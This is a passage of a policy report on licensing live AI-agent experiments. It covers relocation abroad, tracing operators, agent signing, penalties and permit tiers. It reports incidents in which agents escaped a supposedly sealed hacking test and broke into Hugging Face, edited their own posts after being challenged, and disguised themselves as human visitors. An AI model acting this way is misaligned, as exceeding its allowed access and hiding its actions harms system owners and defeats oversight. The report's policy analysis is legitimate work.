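In early 2014, Amazon started asking the FAA for permission to test delivery drones outdoors, when American rules were much stricter for companies than for hobbyists. In *Testimony of Paul Misener* (2015), an Amazon vice president told senators that approval had taken more than half a year, by which time the approved drone was obsolete. He said Amazon had never waited more than one or two months in other countries. The company was already flying drones in Britain, and the Guardian reported that it had another site in British Columbia, about 2,000 feet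 from the US border.

In July 2016 the British authorities gave Amazon permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight and to let one person control several at once, according to Amazon's *New Programme Will Explore the Safe Use of Drones for Delivery* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Amazon is taking its experimental delivery drones to Britain* reports that the FAA did not then allow flights beyond the operator's sight. Amazon seems to have taken its early tests abroad because of delays, and probably took some of the later ones abroad because of a prohibition.

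Misener was lobbying for looser rules, so he had reason to stress the delay. Amazon, unlike Uber, moved to a place with an active regulator. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority took part in the 2016 tests and planned to use the results in writing future rules. Moving a test abroad doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous if the new regulator is competent.

### Drug trials in Australia and China

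Far more medical research has moved abroad, but the causes are harder to separate. *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that North American biotech companies sponsor 42% of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials. It estimates that a company takes about 19 months to go from choosing a drug to giving the first dose in Australia, compared with 26.5 months in the United States.

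The FDA's 30-day review explains little of this gap. More of it comes from preparing manufacturing data before applying, which companies often do because they are unsure what the FDA will demand. Hospitals' contracts and ethics reviews add several months. Australia also refunds 43.5% of eligible research spending to companies that have no revenue yet, so some would go there even if the rules were identical. The estimates come partly from interviews with people in the industry, who would benefit from looser American rules.

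IFP found no evidence, across more than 18,000 trials since 2006, that Australia's speed had made trials less safe. Serious harm is rare in early trials, so a small difference would be hard to detect. But Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), which summarizes an expert meeting that January, also calls Australia's safety record remarkable.

The figures for China are larger but are weaker evidence of relocation. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reports that China overtook the United States in phase 1 trials in 2021 and registered 39% of the world's clinical trials in 2024. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that China had been starting four times as many phase 1 trials as the United States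 since at least 2024.

These totals include Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home, which is not relocation. China has also made biotechnology a national priority and invested heavily in it. Some American companies run trials in China to save time and money, but the totals do not show how many, or how many would have stayed in the United States under faster American rules.

The experts at the Duke meeting were more worried about China than about Australia. They warned that standards for consent vary abroad and that trials may get less oversight. The FDA acknowledges that it has less power to oversee safety when trials leave the country. An American restriction on AI agents could weaken oversight in the same way, since American officials would probably learn less about experiments that had moved.

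### Stem cell scientists who stayed

In July 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher, announced he was leaving the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in England. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that American scientists expected others to follow. That August, President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines.

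No large migration of scientists seems to have followed. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (2006) points out that Pedersen had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, though he cited political uncertainty as a reason. Studies found that American publications in the field did fall behind, but did not link this to scientists leaving. A survey found that stem cell scientists got more job offers than other biomedical researchers, but BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* reports that too few offers came from abroad to support firm conclusions.

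Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited the main discoveries in stem cell research and compared them with papers citing discoveries in RNA interference, another new field that the policy did not affect. American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered.

Researchers at elite universities, who found other funding, and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. Research therefore moved abroad more easily than researchers did. Similarly, a scientist barred from running an AI agent might design an experiment at home and have a colleague abroad run it.

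The comparison with Bush's stem cell policy probably understates how many researchers a ban would drive abroad. Bush restricted only federal money, so scientists could continue with private funds or, later, state funds, such as the $3 billion that California voters approved for stem cell research in 2004. Researchers barred by law from running live experiments could not get around the ban by finding other funding.

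### The dispute over gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (HHS, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause*, 2014). Critics later cited work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as evidence that American money had kept funding such experiments in China. At a U.S. House hearing in May 2024, one speaker said that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit with a federal grant, had outsourced its laboratory work to Wuhan.

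That does not show the pause moved the research abroad. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, and Wuhan was part of the project from the beginning. The pause also applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so moving an experiment to China would not have made it eligible for funding.

The main dispute is over whether the pause covered the work. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the research, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that NIH reviewers decided in 2016 that it did not, relying largely on EcoHealth's assurances and the Wuhan institute's reputation. ASBMB's *Gain of function research* says that Senator Rand Paul later accused the NIH of breaking the pause, and that Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that awarded the grant, denied that the experiments were gain-of-function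 research. It also says there is no evidence that NIH-funded research started the COVID-19 pandemic.

Nobody has a reliable count of experiments that left the United States because of the pause, so the case is poor evidence that restrictions drive research abroad. It better supports the claim that officials struggle to supervise work in another country, even when they fund it.

### Why moving an agent is different

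When Uber moved 16 self-driving cars from San Francisco to Tempe, the risk shifted from pedestrians in one city to pedestrians in the other. An online experiment can move abroad and still affect the same people. If a Californian regulator refused an experiment on volunteers who maintain free software, a partner in another country could run the same agent and write to the same volunteers.

The incidents of 2026 had already crossed borders. AISI is a British institute, but its agents approached people through GitHub, an American site with users worldwide. The agents would have done much the same if AISI had been in Canada.

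Some agent experiments mainly affect people in one place. The Stockholm café mostly affected job applicants, bakers and officials in Stockholm, so running it there spared people in San Francisco. Language and national internet controls can also limit an agent's reach. But making an operator leave a country would not by itself protect people there from an agent on the open web.

Moving an agent is also much cheaper than moving a fleet of cars, though renting a computer abroad might not be enough. A well-drafted rule would still apply to a student in California who controls an agent on a server in Singapore, because she is the operator and she is in California. To avoid the rule, she would need somebody abroad to take control of the agent. A company with a foreign office could arrange that quickly, while most students would have to find a willing partner.

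### When a restriction would reduce incidents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators in one country run 100 experiments a year and 1% of them cause an incident, for an expected total of one incident a year. The government then bars 40 of the experiments. Twenty stop, and the other 20 move abroad, where weaker supervision doubles their incident rate to 2%. The 60 that remain cause an expected 0.6 incidents a year and the 20 that moved cause 0.4, so the expected total is still one, even though the country has lost 40 experiments.

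With a physical test, such as a trial of a self-driving car, the home country's figure would fall to 0.6 incidents. The other 0.4 would happen to people in the countries that accepted the tests.

For agents, the effect on risk depends on how many experiments move abroad and how much more dangerous they become there. Each row below assumes that the government bars the same 40 experiments and that agents run abroad can still reach people at home.

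| Experiments that move | Incident rate after moving | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None run | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 36 | 2% | 1.32 |
| 20 | 4% | 1.40 |

If a share *m* of the barred experiments moves abroad, and moving multiplies their incident rate by *k*, the restriction reduces incidents only when *m* × *k* is less than 1. The benefit disappears once half of the experiments move if moving doubles the rate, or once a quarter move if it quadruples the rate. These limits are the same even if the barred experiments were already riskier than the others.

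The example leaves out operators who secretly keep running experiments at home. It also assumes that every incident affects the home country. If half the incidents from relocated experiments affected foreigners instead, the home country's figure in the original example would fall to 0.8, while the world's would stay at 1.0.

No one knows the values of *m* and *k* for agents. Uber's departure and the stem cell case suggest that *m* can be small, and Amazon's tests in Britain suggest that *k* can be close to 1. If both are, a restriction would prevent incidents. But *m* probably depends on whom the government bars. Andon Labs already runs businesses in more than one country and could easily move an experiment, while a hobbyist would be more likely to give up. A rule that barred companies would therefore probably cause more relocation than one that barred individuals.

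### Rules that reach across borders

A government could try to apply its rules to foreign experiments that have effects in its territory. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign providers and deployers if people use their system's output in the EU. It is unclear whether someone who opens an unwanted email from an agent "uses" its output, but lawmakers could write a clearer rule for experiments, based on whom the agent contacts.

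Such a rule would be difficult to enforce abroad. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database that included photographs of Dutch people. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. An operator with no money or staff in a country can often ignore that country's fines, at least until it wants to do business there.

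Courts have more power over domestic operators than foreign ones. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court in September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state of California filed its own suit on November 16. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it cannot easily ignore a California court. If the company had lost the right to run such tests and a foreign partner had run them instead, both suits would have been harder to bring.

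The victim would also have to identify the partner. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and that somebody authorized it, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Governments could require foreign operators to appoint a local representative, as the EU generally does for sponsors of drug trials, and make that representative liable. But an operator who moved abroad to avoid applying for permission is unlikely to appoint one.

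Governments have more leverage when they control access to a market. The FDA accepts data from a foreign trial that it did not authorize only if the trial followed good clinical practice and the FDA can inspect the site if necessary. This matters to drug companies because they want to sell in the United States, and Cooley notes that 80% of applications to sell a drug there included foreign data by 2010. The condition's effectiveness depends on the inspections, though, and the Duke experts wanted stronger checks on trial sites in countries such as China.

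A government could refuse to let a company sell an agent unless the company had followed certain rules in all its experiments, including those abroad. That would probably influence OpenAI or Google, which want customers in every large market. It would have no effect on a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model and sells nothing, or on a university that only wants to publish a paper.

Agreements between countries could remove the reason to move experiments abroad. Even Amazon wanted common rules for drones, and Misener urged the FAA to work on them with an international group of aviation officials. For AI agents, countries could recognize each other's permits and agree to investigate complaints from abroad.

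Some countries already cooperate against hacking under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that requires its members to make hacking a crime and help each other investigate it. But China and Russia have not joined, and the treaty would do little about an agent that merely deceives volunteers or wastes their time. Countries are also often unwilling to extradite someone for an act that is legal under their own laws, such as running an experiment without another country's permit.

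### The argument from competition with China

Senators debated a related objection at a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, 2026. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing AI development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed stopping, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

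Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents loose in its tightly controlled economy and society.

The senators were discussing limits on AI development, which would hold the United States back much more than a rule about live experiments. Under such a rule, companies could still train new models and test them in sealed environments. If the rule barred only hobbyists, the country would lose some useful security research but little of its lead in building models. The competition argument is stronger against a rule that bars AI companies, because they could no longer use live experiments to find faults that simulations miss, while their Chinese rivals still could.

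Gallego's reply is plausible for experiments on people in China. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because a government can protect its own internet users while ignoring agents that write to foreigners. Neither restricting American experiments nor letting more Americans run them would stop those agents. American regulators could, however, control OpenAI and Anthropic without China's agreement, and both companies were among the operators behind the break-ins of 2026.

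## Could a regulator find an unlicensed experiment?

Even within its own country, a government can enforce a rule about which organizations may run experiments only against operators it can identify. A regulator would probably learn of most unlicensed experiments from complaints, because searching for them directly would be very unlikely to work. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare, a company that filters visits to a large share of the world's websites, is now automated. An agent in an experiment sends the same kind of requests as an agent doing somebody's shopping. The regulator would have to start with one suspicious action and trace it back to the operator.

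### From a complaint to an operator

Suppose a volunteer who maintains free software receives a malicious code change from an account he doesn't know. He can see a username and the code, but other organizations hold more useful records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The website | Email address, sign-up date, network addresses | The email address may be a throwaway |
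| Network address | The internet provider | Which subscriber was using the address | Many people may share it, or it may belong to a service that hides users |
| Rented computer | The hosting company | The customer's name and payment details | The details may be false, or the company may be abroad |
| Model account | The model provider | The operator's instructions and the agent's replies | The provider may keep no logs |

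The volunteer can't demand any of these records himself. In the United States he could sue the unknown operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the website to identify the account holder, but he would need a plausible legal claim, and having wasted an evening probably doesn't give him one. Police can get records in a criminal investigation. The Stored Communications Act lets an American agency obtain a subscriber's name, address, payment details and network addresses with a subpoena, but only if some other law gives the agency the power to issue one. Congress would therefore have to give a new regulator for AI agents subpoena power as well as the power to issue permits. Even then, the regulator would generally need a warrant to read the contents of messages.

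The regulator also has to follow a chain of records to identify who ran the experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that network addresses are reassigned, so the internet provider needs the exact time as well as the address to identify the customer. If the address belongs to a hosting company, the regulator then has to ask that company which of its customers was using it.

The model provider's logs are the most valuable because they can contain the operator's instructions, which may show whether the run was an experiment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) says that a company that runs an agent for its users can by default see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. But some providers promise business customers not to keep logs, and Google's version of that promise allowed it to keep them for at most 72 hours. The volunteer's complaint also wouldn't reveal which model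 wrote the code, so the regulator might have to ask every large provider to search its logs for the code. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home has no model provider or hosting company that could identify him, but his internet provider can still identify the household if he connects openly. If he uses a VPN, a service that replaces his network address with its own, and the VPN keeps no records, a regulator probably can't trace him any further unless he makes a mistake, such as reusing an old email address. In the matplotlib case, the operator came forward voluntarily.

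### Agents that sign their requests

A regulator could trace an agent to its operator more easily if agents had to carry identification. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person's or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it when somebody needed a remedy, much as internet providers do in criminal cases. An agent's ID could also list its tools and level of human oversight, and link it to any agents it creates.

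Someone would have to check these claims, and the history of online certificates is discouraging. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that its certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

The nearest thing in use is Web Bot Auth, a draft technical standard. As *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes, the agent's operator holds a secret key, publishes a matching public key on its web domain, and signs every request the agent sends. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Without this, an agent identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string, which any other program can copy.

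A signature usually identifies a service rather than a person. If ChatGPT's agent submits the malicious code, the signature leads to OpenAI, and the regulator can go straight to the company that knows the account. That is a real improvement on the four-step search, but the website still can't tell which of OpenAI's customers was responsible. Cloudflare has introduced a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one user without giving a name. A site can use it to act against one abusive user without shutting out everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare designed its proposals for agents that a company hosts, and it treats agents on a user's own machine separately.

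Signing would also give a regulator little control after a permit ends. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator has to remove the key from its own domain, and websites go on accepting the signature until they next refresh their copy of the key.

Adoption of signed requests is growing from a low base. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and worked from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Since then, Google has begun signing some of its agent's requests. Amazon now signs requests from its hosted browser, but with a key that its customers share. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, planned to finish the specifications by April 2026, but its working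 group did not adopt the main draft until September 1.

The drafts also differ on how much a website should learn about a bot's operator. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) sets out a form on which an operator gives its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The stated purpose would be useful to a regulator, but it is self-reported. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites sort wanted bots from unwanted ones without tying a request to a particular sender. A journalist or whistleblower may have good reason to use an agent anonymously, but the system would also remove the evidence that signing was supposed to give a regulator looking for an unlicensed experiment.

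### Sites that admit only registered agents

Websites could refuse any agent that isn't on a register. Cloudflare already runs a directory of agents. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that an operator joins by filling in a form, agreeing to Cloudflare's policy and signing its requests, and that Cloudflare checks the signatures. The first members were ChatGPT's agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In *BotBase for Operators* (2026), Cloudflare added a way for operators to declare how their bots use a site's content. Being listed doesn't guarantee good conduct, and in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) Cloudflare announced continuing checks on whether listed bots respect each site's preferences.

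The directory suits large operators better than small ones. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical blog post, reports that Cloudflare requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes inactive entries. A student whose agent contacts 20 software projects might never generate enough traffic to qualify.

An unlicensed experimenter would also lose access to some websites if her agent honestly identified itself as an AI. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with pairs of requests that differed only in the user-agent string, which named an ordinary browser in one request and ChatGPT's page reader in the other. The sites refused the second request 21% of the time and sent it an altered page another 5% of the time, but they refused a made-up bot only 5.7% of the time. A real AI company's page reader, which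 sites can verify by its network address, got through to 77% of the pages that had refused an imitation.

Verification therefore helps those who can get it, while everyone else does best by pretending to be a person. *FP-Agent* (2026) finds that many browsing agents already look human to a site that checks only the network address and user-agent string, and that some do not identify themselves. This may be legal. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), an American appeals court in August 2026 lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer chose not to have it identify itself. The ruling did not settle the case, but until the law is clearer, a regulator can't assume that unlabeled agents are breaking it.

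Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a public register of agents for large platforms, but it would not give the operator of an unregistered agent any reason to stop disguising it as a human visitor.

### Checking customers

Model providers can also check who their customers are. Anthropic may ask for a passport or other government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, though its *Identity verification on Claude* limits this to "a few use cases". SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a narrower use for the check that began in July 2026, as part of the appeals process for a small group of flagged accounts. OpenAI, by contrast, has required developers since April 2025 to verify an organization before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID can verify only one organization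 every 90 days, according to a Chinese news report on the requirement, 凤凰网科技's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026).

These checks would help a regulator learn who holds an account, but a rule based on organization type also depends on whom that person is acting for. A passport doesn't show whether its owner works for a university, or whether a professor is running an agent for her laboratory or for herself. Somebody can also pass the check and then lend the account to a friend. Wrongful refusals are hard to detect from outside. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after ID checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

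Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could make similar checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). The rule would also cover proxy services, which pass on traffic under their own network address (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*). But AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*), and it would not cover an American hobbyist.

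*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies watch for large deployments, which use a lot of computing power. This could help a regulator find something like the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, but it would miss the student, whose single agent uses about as much computing power as a small website.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act to help organizations find the agents running on their own networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year after the bill became law to produce guidance. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the guidance would cover keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's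 word, monitoring them in real time, and being able to cut off their access at any moment. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the standards would include tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

The standards would be voluntary for most organizations. Federal agencies would have to apply them, and the bill would push contractors bidding for federal work to do so.

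For unlicensed experiments, the bill would mostly improve the evidence about operators who are already easy to find. Tamper-proof logs would help an investigator. AISI's agent edited its own posts after someone challenged it, and a log that neither the agent nor its operator could alter would preserve the originals. An inventory could also help a company like OpenAI notice that a test was still running after it should have stopped. But organizations would keep these records about themselves, and the bill would not create a central list for a regulator to search. A private individual with one agent on a laptop would have no reason to keep an inventory.

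### Calling an experiment a product

A regulator that finds the operator must still determine whether the operator needed a permit. If experiments require one and product launches do not, a company can call its experiment a product. A shop like Andon Market could drop the word "experiment" from its publicity and keep selling the same candles and collecting the same data.

Calling an experiment a product launch helps a company get around the restriction only where products face lighter rules than experiments. A drug company gains nothing by calling a trial a launch, because selling an unapproved drug is generally illegal. Most AI agents need no approval before sale, so their makers would have a strong reason to relabel experiments as launches.

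Universities would find it harder to present an experiment as a product launch, since they seldom have a product. A permit meant for everybody could therefore end up binding mainly academics. To see whether a launch was really an experiment, the regulator could check the operator's private documents, such as a research plan or a draft paper. That might work at first, but lawyers would soon advise their clients to write less down. A rule that barred individuals but admitted companies would have another gap, because forming a company is cheap and quick.

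One solution is to require permits for both experiments and products. *Visibility into AI Agents* counts an agent as deployed whenever it is in use, whether by the public, by selected customers or only inside the company that built it. A permit rule based on that definition would cover Anthropic's office shop, Andon Market and consumer products such as Meta's Muse, so a company could not avoid the rule by relabelling an experiment as a product.

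Requiring permits for product launches and major updates as well as experiments would mean licensing the whole agent industry in order to control a small part of it. It would also greatly increase the number of applications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has 20 reviewers who can each assess 50 applications a year, and that operators want to run 600 experiments a year. The reviewers can assess all 600. If 9,000 product launches and major updates also need permits, they can assess only 1,000 of the 9,600 applications, and the backlog grows by 8,600 a year. The government could employ nearly ten times as many reviewers, or it could approve applications automatically after a deadline, in which case most would get no review.

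The alternative is to define an experiment by how many people an agent can affect without their agreement. A regulator could require a permit whenever an agent can contact more than 100 such people, whatever the operator calls the project. The student could then test her agent on 20 willing projects without a permit, but would need one before approaching 200 that had not agreed. A small product for a company's own staff would also need no permit.

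An exposure rule would still cover popular products that do little harm, such as an agent that books restaurant tables. Exempting ordinary purchases and bookings would help, though a badly run agent can do damage with purchases too. Operators could also evade the rule by splitting one experiment among ten accounts that each contact 90 people. To count those people together, the regulator would have to know that the same person ran all ten accounts, which brings back the tracing problem.

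It also matters whether the regulator counts the people an agent is supposed to contact or everyone it could contact. OpenAI's hacking test wasn't supposed to contact anyone, so counting only intended contacts would have let it go ahead. If the regulator counted possible contacts, almost any agent with an internet connection would need a permit, unless its operator could prove that software limited what it could reach. Counting possible contacts seems better for agents with hacking skills, despite the extra work, though intended contacts are probably enough for an agent that can only fill in forms on one website.

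### Whom a penalty can reach

Universities and large AI companies are the easiest operators to punish. They have known addresses, money and reputations, and they may depend on grants or government contracts. California could sue OpenAI because OpenAI was easy to find. A small company can also be found, but it may have little money, and its owners can close it and start another. Unless the law made the owners personally liable, a regulator might collect almost none of a large fine.

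Some proposed penalties would not apply to small operators. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order dangerous AI systems to shut down. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. But according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover only companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, so a startup that runs cafés or a hobbyist would be exempt.

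The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If complying with a permit rule costs *C* and the regulator catches a share *p* of violators, a fine must exceed *C* / *p* to deter someone who cares only about money. Suppose compliance costs $5,000. If a university has an 80% chance of getting caught, any fine above $6,250 should be enough. If an anonymous individual has a 5% chance, the fine must exceed $100,000. But someone with $10,000 in savings can lose at most $10,000, so no fine would deter him unless the regulator caught more than half of such people.

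The government could instead threaten prison, which could deter even operators who have no savings to lose. That might be fair for someone who released an agent with hacking skills and no filters, though existing hacking laws may already cover him if the agent breaks into anything. Prison would be absurd for someone whose agent submits unwanted bug fixes. In minor cases, the website will most likely just close an anonymous operator's account, and he can open another the same day.

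## What could permission depend on instead?

A government could decide who may run live experiments with AI agents without asking what kind of organization is applying. It could look at what the agent might do, whether somebody can pay for any damage, or whether the owners of the affected systems agree. It could also regulate only the developers that spend the most on AI, or have a committee judge each experiment individually.

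### Three tiers of activity

Under an activity rule, a regulator would sort experiments into tiers by the agent's capability, its permissions, the number of bystanders it can reach and whether anyone can undo any harm it causes. No known law applies such tiers to agent experiments. The tiers below are illustrative, and the limit of 100 bystanders is invented.

| Tier | Which experiments | What the operator must do | Example |
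|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model has its usual filters, can reach at most 100 bystanders and can do nothing irreversible | Nothing beforehand, but report any accident that affects outsiders | The first round of Project Vend |
| 2 | The model has its usual filters, but it can reach more than 100 bystanders or spend real money in public | Register the experiment, label the agent as an AI and name a person who can stop it | The Stockholm café |
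| 3 | The agent has hacking skills and no filters, poses as a human to strangers, or could do serious harm that nobody can undo | Wait for approval, which depends on an outside check | AISI's hacking test |

An experiment's tier should depend on its most worrying feature. Suppose the regulator instead scored each of the four features from 1 to 3 and averaged them. OpenAI's July 2026 run would get 3 for capability and 3 for irreversible harm, since nobody can take back stolen data. But it would get 1 for permissions and 1 for bystanders, because OpenAI believed the test was sealed. The average would be 2, so the run would have needed no approval.

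Lawmakers who want to regulate AI by what it does can follow the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems mainly by their use. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would instead have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Signs of danger go out of date, so rules based on them can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was better at coding than many larger ones. It came out in the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would almost certainly not have covered it. Rules based on use can instead cover too much. A Texas bill on "high-risk" decisions might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

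Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a dangerous ability triggers the rules, developers have a reason not to look for one. This is a serious problem for experiments, because their purpose is to find out what an agent can do. A regulator could reduce the problem by basing permission on settings the operator chooses instead of test scores, such as whether the filters are off and which accounts the agent can use. But the regulator would still depend on the operator to describe those settings accurately, and OpenAI made an honest mistake about its own.

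### A sponsor who can pay

A duty rule would let anyone run an experiment if they named themselves as its sponsor, as in a drug trial, and held insurance or a bond. An insurer bears the loss itself, whereas the company that issues a bond, called a surety, pays victims up to a fixed sum and then recovers the money from the sponsor. A bond therefore protects victims while still making the sponsor pay for carelessness.

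California already has part of such a rule. Since January 2026 its Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Defendants can still make other arguments, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The law doesn't require anyone to set money aside for damages.

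Insurers could do some of the regulator's work. Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of causing $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is $10,000, and the insurer would charge more than that to make a profit. If live monitoring cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $2,500, so the insurer would have good reason to offer a discount for monitoring. But insurers need past claims to estimate these chances, and agents have produced few.

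Insurance may also be hardest to get for the most dangerous experiments. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies in November, cites a warning Anthropic gave investors that month. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies list remote possibilities in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, a duty rule that relies on insurance would work well for a small experiment like the Stockholm café but much less well for an agent that can break into a hospital.

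### Asking the owner

Under a consent rule, an agent could use a computer system only if the system's owner had agreed. Hacking law already works roughly like this, and a California court may soon have to decide how it applies to an agent that escapes from a test.

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from doing either, and from unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm. LASST isn't asking for an order against AI agents in general, but its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an order against OpenAI would push the whole industry to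 change how it develops them.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that the suit is "completely without merit". The case still seems to be pending, with no known ruling as of early December.

LASST first has to show that it can sue, because it was not the victim of the break-in. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that OpenAI's conduct made LASST divert work and resources to responding to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna.

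The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI did not realize that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until days later. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", because they switched off the safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. The California law against blaming the AI only partly helps LASST, because it doesn't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

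Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that the test does not look like criminal recklessness, because removing safeguards is the normal way to measure a model's hacking skills and OpenAI clearly meant to contain the model. LASST's suit is civil, but OpenAI could make much the same argument against it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) sees more risk for OpenAI under federal law. It cites a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. But Morris deliberately released his program onto the network, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents off it.

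Even if LASST wins, an order against "knowingly" accessing computers would mostly repeat what the law already forbids. It would let LASST return to court quickly if OpenAI did it again, but might not cover another accident. An order against unfair practices could do more, because it might restrict how OpenAI runs its tests.

Permission could depend on the consent of a system's owner, who usually knows best what would damage it. This would require no new regulator, but owners may not want to enforce their rights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, for example, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

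A strict consent rule would also make most experiments on the open web impossible, since an agent looking for a cheap flight may visit dozens of sites. It isn't always clear what counts as agreement, either. The owner of a wiki that anyone can edit may or may not have agreed to edits by an agent. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites, a week after finding agents that posted messages on an obscure German wiki. The researchers believe the agents on the 12 sites were authorized to use the web, but that authorization came from OpenAI, not the sites.

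Owners can also have bad reasons to refuse. A shop that charges some customers more than others would not welcome a researcher's agent that compares prices. A website's owner can also agree to an experiment that its users would hate.

### Counting a developer's spending

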